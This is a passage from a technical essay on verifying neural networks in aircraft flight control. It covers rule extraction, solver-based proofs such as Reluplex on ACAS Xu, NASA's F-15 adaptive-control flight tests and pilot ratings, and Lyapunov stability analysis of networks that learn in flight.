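The clearest use of the rules is to compare their ranges with the limits in the requirements. Darrah and colleagues gave the example of a network whose first two nodes start with all their values at zero. An aircraft in flight never has a speed or altitude of zero, so these nodes could distort the network's regions and extend them beyond the flight envelope. A rule with a range that includes Mach 0 would reveal the mistake, which an engineer could easily miss in a list of weights.

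Rules can also help when a requirement is vague, such as one for derivatives that change smoothly across the flight envelope. In the three sample rules that Darrah and colleagues printed for flight data, the ranges for the same pitching-moment derivative are 0.346 to 0.409, 0.406 to 0.478 and 0.274 to 0.405. The first two ranges overlap slightly, and the second and third almost meet. This is consistent with a smooth change but doesn't prove one, because a rule gives only the lowest and highest values, not where in the region they occur.

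Two of the four outputs are exactly zero in all three sample rules. Perhaps the data contained nothing to learn about those derivatives, or perhaps the network failed to learn what was there. A reviewer can't tell which from the rules, but can use them to identify which outputs to investigate.

### Where the rules fall short

A rule of this kind sets a lower and an upper limit for each input separately, so it describes a box. The real border between two nodes runs halfway between them and usually slants across several inputs. The boxes can therefore overlap or leave gaps. The three sample rules leave a gap just above 20,264 feet. At 20,268 feet none of them applies, although the network would still return a value.

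A later geometric version of the method produced better rules, which agreed with a trained network 100 per cent of the time. But describing a slanting border exactly requires conditions that combine several inputs, such as "twice the scaled speed plus the scaled angle of attack is above 1.3", and a region may have many borders. Darrah and colleagues had warned that such rules could become as hard to understand as the network's weights.

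Even simple rules are hard to understand when there are many of them. Each sample rule contains 16 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of four inputs and four outputs. A network with 500 nodes would have 500 such rules, containing 8,000 numbers in total. A program could compare them all with the requirements, but few people could read them and understand how the network behaves.

Rule extraction had a more basic limitation on the F-15 because the Dynamic Cell Structure kept learning, so a set of rules was accurate only at the moment of extraction. Engineers could extract rules repeatedly and study how they changed, which might show whether the network retained its earlier learning after a simulated failure. But they could not review in advance the rules the network would form during a failure it had not encountered before.

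Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method*, argued that rule extraction fits the basic definition of a formal method, a technique that uses logic and discrete mathematics to specify and check software. This is reasonable when the rules match the network exactly, because engineers could then give them to a model checker, a program that searches every possible state of a system for a violation. If the rules match the network only 82 per cent of the time, a proof about the rules may not hold for the network. Approximate rules are therefore useful for finding mistakes, but not for proving that there are none.

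### Proofs by solver

In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella published a method that works on the network itself, without a grid or a reference function. Engineers state a property, such as "the output never exceeds 0.9 for inputs in this range". A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, then looks for an input that violates the property.

Solvers have difficulty with curved functions such as tanh, so the method starts with a rough description of each neuron. For example, it records only that a neuron's output is between 0 and 0.77 when its weighted sum is between 0 and 1. If nothing this description allows violates the property, the real network can't violate it either. If the solver finds a violation, the method runs the real network on the same input. If the real output also violates the property, the network has a fault. Otherwise, the violation came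 from the rough description, and the method divides the ranges into smaller ones and tries again.

The idea was sound, but the networks were tiny. Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019) noted in *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* that Pulina and Tacchella demonstrated it on only 20 nodes. The F-15's pre-trained networks could have had more nodes than that in total. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the field's later growth to the discovery that tiny changes to a picture can make an advanced network misclassify it.

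The best-known result of that period concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the FAA was developing. The system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. According to Katz (2018), in *Verification of ML*, its developers first used a 2-gigabyte look-up table and then replaced it with neural networks of 3 megabytes. Hull and colleagues had studied the same kind of replacement sixteen years earlier.

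In 2017 Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a solver called Reluplex. The networks used a simpler activation function than tanh, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative weighted sum and the sum itself for a positive one. Each neuron is therefore in one of two states, and once the states are known, the network is a linear formula. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, and decides a neuron's state only when it has to, so it can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

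### The networks that tools can handle now

Exact proofs are still hard for large networks. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons and considered modern large networks out of reach. They were arguing for a rival statistical method, so their figure is best read as a rough guide. The difficulty also depends on the property being proved. If a proof covers only a small region around one input, most neurons stay in the same state across that region, so the solver has far fewer combinations to consider.

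Approximate tools can handle larger networks. They follow a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculate a range certain to contain every possible output. Hains and colleagues describe one such tool, AI², which its developers tested on 20 networks, including image-recognition networks. The calculated ranges are imprecise, and Khedr and Shoukry explain in *DeepBern-Nets* that they get looser as the number of layers grows. A tool may then be unable to confirm a property that is true.

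The statistical method that Levy and Perl recommend resembles Zakrzewski's random sampling. It tests many small random changes to an input and estimates how often they would cause a wrong answer. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed by less than 1 per cent from exact calculations, and it took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. To estimate low failure rates, it fits a normal distribution to the network's scores, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow one. A poor fit most affects the estimates for the rarest failures.

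### Choosing what to prove

These tools can prove only the properties that someone has written down. Suppose a proof shows that a collision-avoidance network always advises a turn when another aircraft is within 500 metres. The proof would be correct even if the network gave no advice about an aircraft two kilometres away that was approaching too fast to avoid later. Engineers would have to notice the omission by analysing hazards or simulating encounters.

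ACAS Xu was a favourable case because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance, speed and direction, which engineers can use to write safety rules. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied networks that process camera images and can have millions of neurons. They found even the specification hard to write, because it has to define the relevant inputs mathematically, and nobody has a formula for which images contain a runway.

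Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property, that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. This is useful against sensor noise and deliberate tampering, but it doesn't establish that the answer is right, since a network that identified every picture as a runway would also have this property.

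## Testing in simulators and in flight

Engineers have to run a neural network inside a flight control system to learn how it behaves there, because a proof about the network alone does not account for computer delays, sensor noise and the pilot's reactions. Mackall and colleagues described four test settings, each with more real equipment than the one before.

| Setting | Real equipment | What it adds |
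|---|---|---|
| Workstation simulation | None | Cheap, repeated checks of the calculations and the control design |
| Simulator with some flight hardware | Some flight processors, data links and a cockpit | Whether the code works on the aircraft's processors, and how the system feels to a pilot |
| Simulator with the full flight control system | The redundant flight computers as well | Faults in the connections, late results, and wrong reactions to failures |
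| Aircraft | Nearly everything | Sensor noise, real actuators, flight wiring and a structure that bends |

To keep costs down, engineers do as much as possible on the workstation and move up a level only after thorough testing at the level below. At the last level, they can also test the aircraft while it is parked by connecting it to a simulation, so that real actuators move while a computer supplies the aerodynamics. Any test on the ground therefore depends on a model of the airflow around the aircraft. The F-15 team noticed its error about the engine nozzles only after flying.

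### Testing the code and its timing

Ordinary software tests suit a pre-trained network because its weights are fixed. Black-box tests of the code cover ordinary calculations, extreme inputs, heavy loads and error handling. White-box tests run every path through a module and check its interfaces bit by bit.

For example, the F-15's software limits the angle of attack to 20 degrees at or below Mach 0.85 or at or above 25,000 feet, and to 14 degrees otherwise. A tester could enter 18 degrees in three cases:

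- At Mach 0.8 and 20,000 feet, the software should leave the angle at 18 degrees.
- At Mach 0.9 and 30,000 feet, it should also leave it at 18.
- At Mach 0.9 and 20,000 feet, it should reduce it to 14.

These cases meet DO-178B's most demanding rule for a decision of the form "X or Y". The network's arithmetic contains hardly any decisions, so a single run executes almost every line. A coverage tool could therefore report close to 100 per cent after one test, whatever the weights.

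The F-15's network had to run about 40 times a second, so each run could take at most 25 milliseconds. A frozen network does the same amount of arithmetic each time, which makes its running time easy to predict. Other programs and traffic on the data links are more likely to cause delays. For a network connected through such links, Mackall and colleagues required timing tests with the whole system running as it would in flight. Under the worst load, the system should still perform adequately or degrade gracefully.

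### Stability margins and injected failures

A flight controller measures the aircraft's motion, moves the control surfaces and measures again. If it reacts too strongly or too late, its corrections get out of step with the motion and the aircraft oscillates. The gain margin is how much stronger the reaction could become before the system became unstable, and the phase margin is how much further it could lag, expressed as an angle. A gain margin of 6 decibels means the reaction could double in strength. A phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) at 5 radians per second allows an extra delay of 0.785/5, or about 0.16 seconds.

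Engineers calculate these margins from a model of the aircraft with constant gains. For a learning network, they must first fix the weights at particular values, and the margins then apply only to those values.

Mackall and colleagues considered failure tests among the most challenging because failures come in many types and combinations. They wanted engineers to test complete failures of every network input as well as "tolerance" failures, in which a reading is wrong but still within its permitted error. The sample specification called for testing the largest such errors on the sensors with little or no backup. The F-15 had a single channel for sideslip and two for angle of attack. A disagreement between two channels doesn't show which reading is correct, and a small one may not trigger any reaction.

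### Choosing among billions of input combinations

The specification also included a test of how small errors in the network's inputs affect the control system. Engineers were to shift eight inputs above and below their normal values at two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet.

| Input | Largest shift either way | Step | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 2 degrees | 0.25 degrees | 17 |
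| Sideslip angle | 2 degrees | 0.25 degrees | 17 |
| Speed | Mach 0.04 | Mach 0.005 | 17 |
| Altitude | 500 feet | 125 feet | 9 |
| Stabilators, canards, rudders and ailerons | 4 degrees | 0.5 degrees | 17 each |

The specification doesn't state whether to shift the inputs one at a time or together. For each flight condition, shifting them one at a time takes 7 × 17 + 9 = 128 settings, while testing every combination takes 17⁷ × 9, or about 3.7 billion. If each simulation run lasted one second, the first plan would take about two minutes per condition and the second 117 years.

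Shifting one input at a time can't reveal a fault that appears only when two readings are wrong together. Testing every setting with at most two shifted inputs takes 6,393 runs, or less than two hours. Testers can reduce this to 289 runs by shifting several inputs in each run and arranging the runs so that each pair of values occurs at least once. These runs could still miss a fault that appears only when three inputs have particular values.

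The choice of flight conditions matters as much. Even with all the combinations, the tests would stay between Mach 0.60 and 0.68 or between Mach 1.31 and 1.39. They would not come near the speed of sound, where Mackall and colleagues advised particular care. They also would not test the 14-degree limit on angle of attack, because one condition is too slow for it and the other too high. A few runs at Mach 0.95 and 20,000 feet would cover conditions that billions of runs around the two chosen points would miss.

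### Generating test flights automatically

A list of settings also doesn't show how inputs change over time. A controller receives a trajectory, a series of readings in which each depends on the ones before. Testers can write trajectories by hand, reuse those from an older version of the system, or record them in a detailed simulator. Taylor and Cukic (2000) considered all three methods expensive and slow when a safety assessment needs many tests, and proposed expanding a small set of conventional trajectories into a large one.

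Automated test generation later had its own chapter in Taylor's 2006 volume. The basic technique appears in earlier work by Taylor (1999), in *Regressive model approach to the generation of test trajectories*:

1. Collect a small set of trajectories. Taylor used data from a Boeing 777 flight simulator.
2. Fit regression models, equations that predict some of the recorded quantities from others.
3. Change the values that go into the equations and calculate new trajectories.

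Suppose the recordings show that each new pitch rate is about 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.5 times the stick movement. From a pitch rate of 2, a stick movement of 1 gives 2.3 and a movement of 3 gives 3.3. The tester can generate as many simulated flights as needed by repeating the calculation with different stick movements. In Taylor's case study of a flight control scheme that detects and compensates for failed sensors, generating data this way was more than a thousand times faster than collecting flight data.

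The new trajectories are only as realistic as the equations. Recordings of an undamaged aircraft contain little information about how it would move with a frozen stabilator, so changing the inputs to the equations wouldn't produce a believable test of that failure. The method is also less suited to controllers that influence their own inputs. If a new controller moved the surfaces differently from the one in the recordings, the real aircraft would leave the generated trajectory, and testers would need a simulator that responds to the controller's commands.

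### Handling qualities in simulation

For a piloted aircraft, the final test is whether a pilot can fly it easily and precisely. Pilots usually rate this on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings of 1 to 3 correspond to Level 1 handling qualities, ratings of 4 to 6 to Level 2, and ratings of 7 to 9 to Level 3. Because the ratings are subjective, engineers look for measurable quantities that predict them.

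Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried this for the second-generation F-15 system. They compared the aircraft's detailed pitch response with a much simpler model:

pitch rate / stick movement = K(s + L)e^(−τs) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

Here s is the variable engineers use to describe how a system responds over time and at different frequencies. K sets the strength of the response, and L depends on how steeply lift rises with angle of attack. The natural frequency ω describes how quickly the nose responds, the damping ζ describes how well the motion settles, and τ is the delay. Military standards give acceptable ranges for quantities like these. At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the undamaged aircraft was clearly in the Level 1 region.

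The team then simulated failures of the canards, which normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable in pitch, by multiplying this movement by factors from −0.5 to 2. A factor of 1 is normal, and a negative factor moves the canards the wrong way. The network noticeably reduced the initial disturbance when the factor was negative, but it did not reduce the smaller disturbances that positive factors caused. After the initial disturbance, the aircraft responded to the stick in the same way with the network on or off. Gupta and colleagues therefore expected the network to leave handling qualities unaffected, although it was meant to improve the handling of a damaged aircraft.

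The simple model matched the undamaged aircraft well, with a natural frequency of 2.9 radians per second, damping of 1.1 and a delay of 0.005 seconds. The fit was worse for the damaged aircraft with a fully trained network, where the closest match had a frequency of 2.02 radians per second, damping of 0.63 and a delay of 0.026 seconds. Gupta and colleagues concluded that effects outside the simple model significantly affect this kind of control. The military criteria are therefore least dependable for damaged aircraft, whose handling engineers most need to predict.

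### First-generation flights, 1999 to 2003

The F-15 team completed its initial flights with the pre-trained network in April 1999. According to Tech Briefs, the network supplied derivatives to the controller at subsonic and supersonic speeds, and the combined system achieved Level 1 handling. The nozzle error that Williams-Hayes described degraded pitch handling, so the Level 1 result may have held only in some flight conditions.

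The network and controller flew again in 2002, and in the summer of 2003 the team tested the learning software with its output still disconnected from the controller. An automated manoeuvre moved the control surfaces at different frequencies for 15 seconds so that the software could separate their effects. In two manoeuvres, the software estimated almost the same correction, 0.0025 and 0.0024, to the derivative that links pitching moment to angle of attack. This correction was more than half the baseline value. Its estimates for the corresponding vertical-force derivative differed more, at 0.0017 and 0.0030.

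Williams-Hayes put the corrections from the first manoeuvre into a simulation, which then matched the flight data more closely. The predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, and the predicted average Cooper-Harper rating by more than two points. NASA announced that the team had met its research objectives, but these required only a passive evaluation of the learning software.

### Preparing the second-generation flights

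In 2006 the learning network's output did reach the controls. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues described the preparations and results in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

The aircraft's software allowed about 450 test configurations, and the team flew only a small subset. It had planned supersonic tests but dropped them because of design difficulties and limited resources. The team cleared the controller for flight between 15,000 and 35,000 feet at speeds up to Mach 0.95. All the handling ratings came from one condition, 20,000 feet at Mach 0.75.

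Boeing tested the software in a simulator with real flight control computers. The pilots found several places where the cockpit interface differed from its specification. The team decided it could tolerate these discrepancies and used its limited resources elsewhere. That was a reasonable choice for an experiment with two trained pilots, but strictly speaking, the software had not passed verification. Turning on the network and a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room confirmed each selection before the crew continued.

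The learning software ran on a single computer with no backup, so the team needed protection against a sudden wrong command. It built a "floating limiter", which placed a window around the network's command. The command could change at full speed inside the window, but the window moved slowly. This allowed the network to build up gradually the large, steady correction that a damaged aircraft might need. If the command stayed at the edge of the window too long, or crossed fixed outer limits, the experimental system disengaged. The limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying, though it disengaged the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively.

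The team also had to protect the aircraft's structure, because unusual combinations of control surface positions can overload parts of it. With the left stabilator frozen 4 degrees from its normal position, for example, the right stabilator moved a further 3 degrees and each aileron more than 5.5 degrees to keep the aircraft level. A model that predicted the loads was too large for the flight control computer's memory, so engineers ran it on the ground and restricted the flights to manoeuvres with predicted loads of no more than 70 per cent of the design limit. The measured loads mostly stayed below this figure, but a few on the ailerons reached 84 per cent.

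### What the pilots reported in 2006

The team simulated two kinds of failure. In one, software changed how the canards responded, at worst moving them half the normal amount in the wrong direction. In the other, it froze the left stabilator at its trim position (the setting for steady flight), or 2 or 4 degrees from it. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked a target through a turn at three times the force of gravity.

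The table shows their Cooper-Harper ratings for holding a precise position. Lower ratings are better. Where there are two numbers, the first is for pitch and the second for sideways control.

| Failure and task | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards reversed, formation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Canards reversed, turning target | 3 | 2 | 2 / 3 | 1.5 / 4 |
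| Stabilator frozen at trim, formation | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| Stabilator frozen at trim, turning target | 4 | 4 | 4 / 5 | 3 to 5 / 4.5 |
| Stabilator 2 degrees from trim, formation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Stabilator 4 degrees from trim, formation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

The network helped most with the canard failure in formation flight. Flight measurements also showed that it brought the pitch response closer to the intended one, a better result than Gupta and colleagues had expected from their simulations. But the failure was milder in the air than in the simulator, so the network had less to improve.

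The network did not consistently improve the ratings with a frozen stabilator. Pilot B gave two ratings of 7 (Level 3) with the network on. Pilot B's pitch rating also worsened from 2.5 to 6 in the turning task with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, a case not included in the table.

The team's target was an improvement of one full level. Pilot A rated the stabilator frozen at trim 5 on the first flight, which a fault in one of the flight control channels ended before Pilot A could try the network. Pilot A later rated the same failure 3 with the network on, but also gave it a 3 without the network on a later flight, so practice is a likelier explanation for the improvement. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not first practised on smaller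 failures. Two pilots were also too few to separate the network's effect from differences in flying style.

### Why the aircraft oscillated in roll

Pilot B's worst ratings came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft and keep the motion going. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the network's weights from the end of each formation flight, held them constant in a mathematical model and changed them one at a time.

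One weight in the pitch network fed roll information into pitch control. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also distorted the roll response. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5, the limit the team had set, would have restored a normal response in the model. The network never made this change, because the roll errors during the oscillation stayed inside the dead zone. A smaller dead zone would let the network respond to the oscillation but could make it too sensitive.

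The aircraft should have responded almost identically to small stick movements with the stabilator frozen at any of the three positions. Pilot B experienced the oscillation at trim and at 2 degrees from trim, but not at 4 degrees. Pilot A did not experience it in any of these formation flights. The final weights differed from one flight to the next. Tests with only Pilot A, or with Pilot B only at 4 degrees, would have missed the problem.

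The usual methods of predicting pilot ratings were not much help either. With the stabilator frozen at trim and without the network, one method used flight measurements to predict an average Cooper-Harper rating of 8.4, but the pilots gave ratings between 3 and 6. Williams-Hayes had used the same kind of estimate to argue that the first-generation corrections would improve handling. The later error doesn't rule out an improvement, but it makes the predicted gain of two points much less certain.

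### What the safe flights prove

The F-15 flights are good evidence that a team can put a learning network into a real flight control system and contain its mistakes. Real sensor noise did not disrupt the learning, and the network did not harm handling when nothing had failed. The flights also let engineers check the project's V&V software against flight data, as Soares and Burken did in *A Flight Test Demonstration of On-line Neural Network Applications in Advanced Aircraft*.

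The safety of the flights depended heavily on arrangements outside the network. The pilots flew high, kept extra distance from other aircraft and had three ways to disengage the experimental system. Disengaging it also removed the simulated failure, so the pilots were again flying a healthy aircraft. The team ruled out larger stabilator failures partly because an unexpected disengagement could have jolted the aircraft too much. Switching off the network would not remove real damage, so these flights can't show how safe the network would be if it were a pilot's only way to get home. There were also far too few flights to establish the very low failure rates that civil aviation requires.

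The team had prepared for the specific failures it tested in flight, and even those required extensive adjustment in the piloted simulator. Bomben and colleagues wrote that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". Burken, Hanson and colleagues later improved the network approach in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. But Smith, Barhorst and Urnes (2010) still counted some of the programme's V&V challenges as unsolved in their review, *Design and Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight Control System*.

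## Why networks that learn in operation were hard to verify

An online-learning network no longer has the weights that engineers tested once it is in flight, and its weights keep changing until it lands. At 80 updates a second, the F-15's Sigma-Pi network could change its weights 48,000 times in ten minutes. Schumann, Gupta and Liu (2010) wrote in *Application of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems* that such continual change limits how far conventional validation can assure reliable performance. Engineers therefore have to check the current weights and also check that the next updates will not make the network dangerous, whatever state it could reach and whatever inputs it could receive.

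### The determinism argument

DO-178B expects software to behave in service as it did in testing, which seems to rule out a program that learns. V. Santhanam of Boeing answered this objection in a 2005 talk, and Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues adopted the answer in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. Adaptive software is deterministic because its learning rule is ordinary arithmetic with no random element. If the software starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, it changes its weights in the same way and produces the same outputs.

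A network that learns in operation behaves the same way each time if it starts from the same weights and receives the same inputs. Engineers can therefore record the starting weights and the inputs during a flight and replay them on the ground to reproduce a fault exactly. They can also repeat old tests after changing the code. Some networks start from random weights, but Nguyen (2018) pointed out in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that designers can avoid this by choosing the weights beforehand.

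However, determinism supports a safety argument only if testers know the starting state and the inputs. In flight, the inputs depend on gusts, sensor noise, the pilot and sometimes damage that nobody has seen before. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, accepted that most controllers are deterministic but noted that the environment they learn from is not. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* likewise states that it is impossible to list every environmental condition in advance.

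A tester can treat each input to a frozen feedforward network separately, but a learning network's answer depends on the whole history of its inputs, which creates far more cases to test. Even if a single input could take only two values, one second of flight at 80 updates per second would allow 2⁸⁰ histories, or about 10²⁴. Many of these histories might leave the network with nearly the same weights, but a tester would have to prove that.

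Jacklin and colleagues saw the difficulty as proving that the learning converges, meaning that it settles on a solution, and that it does so repeatably, quickly and without becoming unstable.

### Dependence on the starting point

Learning by small downhill steps can end in a local minimum, and which minimum it reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is

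E = w⁴/4 − w²/2 + w/10 + 0.4

This curve has two low points, one near w = −1.05 with an error of about 0.05, and one near w = 0.95 with an error of about 0.25. Learning that starts at w = 0.05 ends at the first, but a start at 0.15 leads to the second, where the error is five times as large and the weight has the opposite sign.

Developers can train a frozen network from many starting points and keep the best result, but a network that learns in flight after an aircraft failure gets only one attempt.

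Local minima are less of a problem for some networks, such as Sigma-Pi networks, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed combinations of the inputs. For a given set of data, the squared error of such a network has no poor local minimum, though it can have many equally good solutions. Jacklin and colleagues noted that networks used for control often have more adjustable parameters than the system they control has ways of moving.

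Suppose a network has two weights and two inputs that always happen to be equal. If the correct output is 1 when both inputs are 1, any two weights that add up to 1 produce it exactly. Gradient descent ends at 0.5 and 0.5 if it starts from 0 and 0, but at 2.5 and −1.5 if it starts from 2 and −2. The two networks give the same output as long as the inputs stay equal, so no test on the earlier data could tell them apart. If a failure then changes the inputs to 1 and 0, the networks return 0.5 and 2.5.

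Always starting from the same weights would make the learning more repeatable, but Jacklin and colleagues did not think this was feasible. A learning controller may have to restart in flight because the computer reboots or because the pilot switches adaptation on, as the F-15 crews did. If the software resets the weights to zero, the starting weights are known, but the aircraft's speed, attitude and damage are not. If it reloads saved weights, they may reflect the aircraft's condition before any damage. Testers have to cover restarts during manoeuvres as well as in steady flight.

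### A learner with one weight

The remaining problems are easier to see in a learner small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the aircraft's response y to an input x is y = ax, where a is a fixed number that the learner doesn't know. The learner predicts wx and corrects its weight w after each measurement:

new w = w + K x (y − wx)

K is the learning gain, which sets the size of the correction. According to Jacklin and colleagues, nearly all algorithms that learn in operation share this general form, adding a gain times an error to the old value.

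The weight error is a − w. Substituting y = ax into the rule shows what one step does to it:

new error = (1 − Kx²) × old error

The table gives the results for K = 0.5, with times based on the F-15's 80 updates a second.

| Input x | Error multiplied each step by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The error never changes |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | Below 1% of its starting value after 919 steps, or about 11.5 seconds |
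| 1 | 0.5 | Below 1% after 7 steps, or less than a tenth of a second |
| 2 | −1 | The error changes sign at every step but never shrinks |
| 2.1 | −1.205 | The error grows to 3.7 times its starting size in 7 steps |

The same code with the same gain can learn almost at once, learn nothing or become unstable, depending only on the input. An engineer can therefore call the learner stable only for a stated range of inputs, and the aircraft may leave that range when something breaks.

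### Learning fast enough

According to Jacklin and colleagues, a learning controller has to produce something useful within a few seconds. The time it needs is the time per update multiplied by the number of updates. Faster computers had shortened each update by 2005, which made more elaborate algorithms practical, but the number of updates still depends on the data. In the table, an input of 0.1 needs more than 130 times as many updates as an input of 1.

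Jacklin and colleagues knew of no general method that could guarantee that a network would learn within a given time without making assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics. Nguyen still listed this problem as unsolved in 2018.

Simulations can show that learning is fast in particular cases. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues ran one of the Dynamic Cell Structure networks on data from an F-15 simulator in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. After the left stabilator locked at 3 degrees, the network took about 50 data frames, or 2.5 seconds, to settle. It took longer when half of the right aileron was missing. Both times would be acceptable if the aircraft could stay under control in the meantime, but results from two failures are weak evidence of how quickly the network would settle after a different one.

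### Learning without becoming unstable

Lowering the gain widens the range of safe inputs but slows learning. When K is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, the one-weight learner's safe input limit rises from 2 to about 4.5. But at an input of 0.1, the learner then needs 4,603 steps, or almost a minute, to reduce its error to 1 per cent.

With several inputs, x² is replaced by the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Jacklin and colleagues noted that analyses of common learning rules give stability conditions in terms of this matrix, which engineers usually don't know for a system that learns in operation. Engineers can estimate it from normal flights, but a damaged aircraft may produce larger inputs in different combinations.

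In this simple case, the program can solve the problem by dividing each correction by 1 + x². The multiplier then becomes 1 − Kx²/(1 + x²). With K = 0.5 it lies between 0.5 and 1 however large the input, so the error can't grow. At x = 2.1 the multiplier is 0.59, and nine steps are enough to reduce the error to 1 per cent.

In an aircraft, the network's output moves the control surfaces, which changes the aircraft's motion, and that motion supplies the network's next inputs. A learning rule that is stable when its inputs don't depend on the network's output can still be unstable inside this loop. Jacklin and colleagues warned that wrong values in a learned model can cause large swings in the control commands, and possibly loss of control.

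Formulas exist for the gain that gives fast and stable learning, but Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that high gains often make the aircraft oscillate rapidly around the desired motion, especially when the sensors are noisy. Engineers usually needed a detailed simulation to find out how far they could raise the gain, so the evidence for a gain depended on how accurately the simulation modeled the damaged aircraft.

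### Learning from noise when control is good

Working well can also cause a controller to lose what it has learned. Once the aircraft is flying as intended, the controls hardly move, and most of the small changes the sensors still report are noise. Jacklin and colleagues explained that a learning algorithm may then relate the tiny control movements to the noise, and that its learned values tend towards zero if this continues.

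The one-weight learner shows how. Suppose its task is to predict the control movement needed for a given change in motion, so x is the measured change in motion and y is the control movement. In steady flight y is zero, while x is noise of about 0.1 in either direction. The rule becomes:

new w = (1 − Kx²) × w

With K = 0.5, the weight shrinks by half a per cent at each step and falls below 1 per cent of its learned value in 11.5 seconds. The controller appears to work normally during this time because it needs no correction, but it has lost its learned response by the time the next gust arrives.

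Engineers can prevent this by adding small deliberate movements to the controls, known as persistent excitation, so that the data always contain something to learn. Jacklin noted in 2008 that this makes control less steady. Passengers might object to the added movements, and a damaged aircraft may have little control movement to spare for them.

The software can also stop the learning when the errors are small, as the F-15's dead zone did. This remedy has a drawback too, because the dead zone kept the network from correcting the roll oscillation in the 2006 flights. Jacklin and colleagues considered both remedies very difficult to verify mathematically, because each adds a switch or a signal that the original analysis of the learning rule did not include.

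### How a Lyapunov proof works

Engineers need a way to cover every possible history without testing each one. A Lyapunov function can do this for some learning rules. It assigns a number to each state, similar to the energy of a marble in a bowl. If every possible step reduces the number, the system must settle.

The F-15 programme planned to use such a proof, and Mackall and colleagues listed the properties that a reviewer should check:

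- The function is continuous and has continuous first derivatives throughout the region of interest.
- It is zero at the equilibrium, the state in which the system should settle.
- It is positive everywhere else.
- It grows without limit as the state moves infinitely far away.
- Its change from one step to the next is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

For the one-weight learner, the square of the weight error is a natural choice. Calling the error e, V = e² is smooth, zero when the weight is right, positive otherwise, and unlimited. Its change in one step is:

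change in V = −Kx² (2 − Kx²) e²

With K = 0.5, the change in V is negative whenever x is between −2 and 2 but not zero. V therefore never rises for any sequence of inputs in that range, however long. Testing could never establish this. At x = 2.1, V grows by 45 per cent in one step.

When x is zero, V stays the same, so the last property on the list fails even though the learner is still stable. Liu and colleagues distinguished three strengths of stability that cover such cases. If V never rises, the system is stable in Lyapunov's sense, meaning that if it starts near the solution, it stays near it. If V always falls, the system is asymptotically stable and approaches the solution from nearby. If it does so from every starting point, it is globally asymptotically stable. The one-weight learner is globally asymptotically stable when x stays at 1, but only stable in Lyapunov's sense when x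 stays at zero. A reviewer who is told that a network is "stable" therefore needs to check which kind was proved.

### Proofs for the F-15's networks

Researchers at West Virginia University applied this method to the networks on the F-15. In the Dynamic Cell Structure, nodes appear, move and disappear, so a function of a fixed list of weights would no longer apply once the list changed. Liu and colleagues instead built their functions by comparing distances within the network with distances in the data, which are still meaningful after the network adds a node.

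In *Stability properties of neural networks*, a chapter in Taylor's volume, Fuller, Yerramalla and Cukic (2006) argued that a suitable Lyapunov function rigorously describes a network's behaviour in every state where the function is defined. They expected that combining proofs based on such functions with statistical methods would give high reliability.

*Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) proves that learning converges within a limited time in the Dynamic Cell Structure, the Sigma-Pi network and Adaline, an early network with a single linear neuron. With one input, Adaline is the one-weight learner described above.

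These proofs apply only to stationary data, meaning the relationship the network is learning doesn't change while it learns. This would be true of an aircraft that suffered one failure and then flew steadily. The failure changes the correct weights, which suddenly increases the error, and the proof applies to the recovery that follows. Yerramalla also developed a way to predict, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. This partly provides the time guarantee that Jacklin and colleagues found missing, but only while the data stay stationary.

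The relationship keeps changing while an aircraft slows down, descends or loses more of a damaged surface. Suppose the number a in the one-weight example rises by 0.01 at every step. With K = 0.5 and x = 1, the weight error settles at about 0.02 instead of falling to zero, which may be harmless. With the same K and x = 0.1, it approaches 2, which may be harmful. For changing data, Yerramalla turned from proofs to software that monitors stability during operation.

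### Assumptions that can fail in flight

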